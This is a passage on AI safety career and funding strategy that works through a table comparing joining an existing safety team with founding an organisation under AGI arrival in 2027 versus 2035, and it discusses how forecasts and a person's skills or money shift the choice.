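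Suppose a person can either join a safety team that is already working or start an organisation that will achieve nothing by 2027 but a lot by 2035. The figures below are in small units of takeover risk. A good future is given a value of 1 if AGI arrives in 2027 and 1.5 if it arrives in 2035.

| | Risk reduced if 2027 | Risk reduced if 2035 | Leverage if 2027 | Leverage if 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
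| Join a team | 2 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Found an organisation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |

If the two dates are equally likely, joining is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5, or 1.75, and founding is worth 1.5. At a 30% chance of 2027, joining is worth 1.65 and founding 2.1. Founding is better if the chance of 2027 is below 43%. Someone who looked only at takeover risk would leave out the second part of leverage and put the threshold at 33%, so they would wrongly choose joining when the chance is between 33% and 43%.

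The values of 1 and 1.5 are very uncertain. Forethought's paper says that the 2027 future might have been rated highest on a different day, and that the method matters more than the numbers. The probabilities have also changed since the paper came out in January 2026. Lifland and his co-authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Many people who trust that forecast would be above the 43% threshold, while those who trust the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel would be far below it.

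Forethought's advice also depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once should probably focus on scenarios where AGI arrives soon, because the field will then be short of skilled people and have more money than it can spend well. Donors should focus on scenarios where AGI arrives closer to 2035, because it takes time to build good organisations with their money. The movement that has supplied much of the field's money and staff has grown by 10% to 25% a year, a rate that would multiply its resources two to six times over eight years. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, may do the most good if AGI is more than ten years away.

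A founder has to spend the first year or so finding skilled people and money. Experienced researchers give up the most by doing this, since they could be useful elsewhere immediately. The people Hobbhahn had in mind, who were good enough to contribute but couldn't find a place, give up much less, though funders trust them least as founders. For them, a small team that can publish something within six months is a better choice than an organisation designed for 2035. The small team has a 75% chance of publishing before AGI arrives even if the median forecast for AGI is early 2028, and it can keep growing if AGI takes longer.
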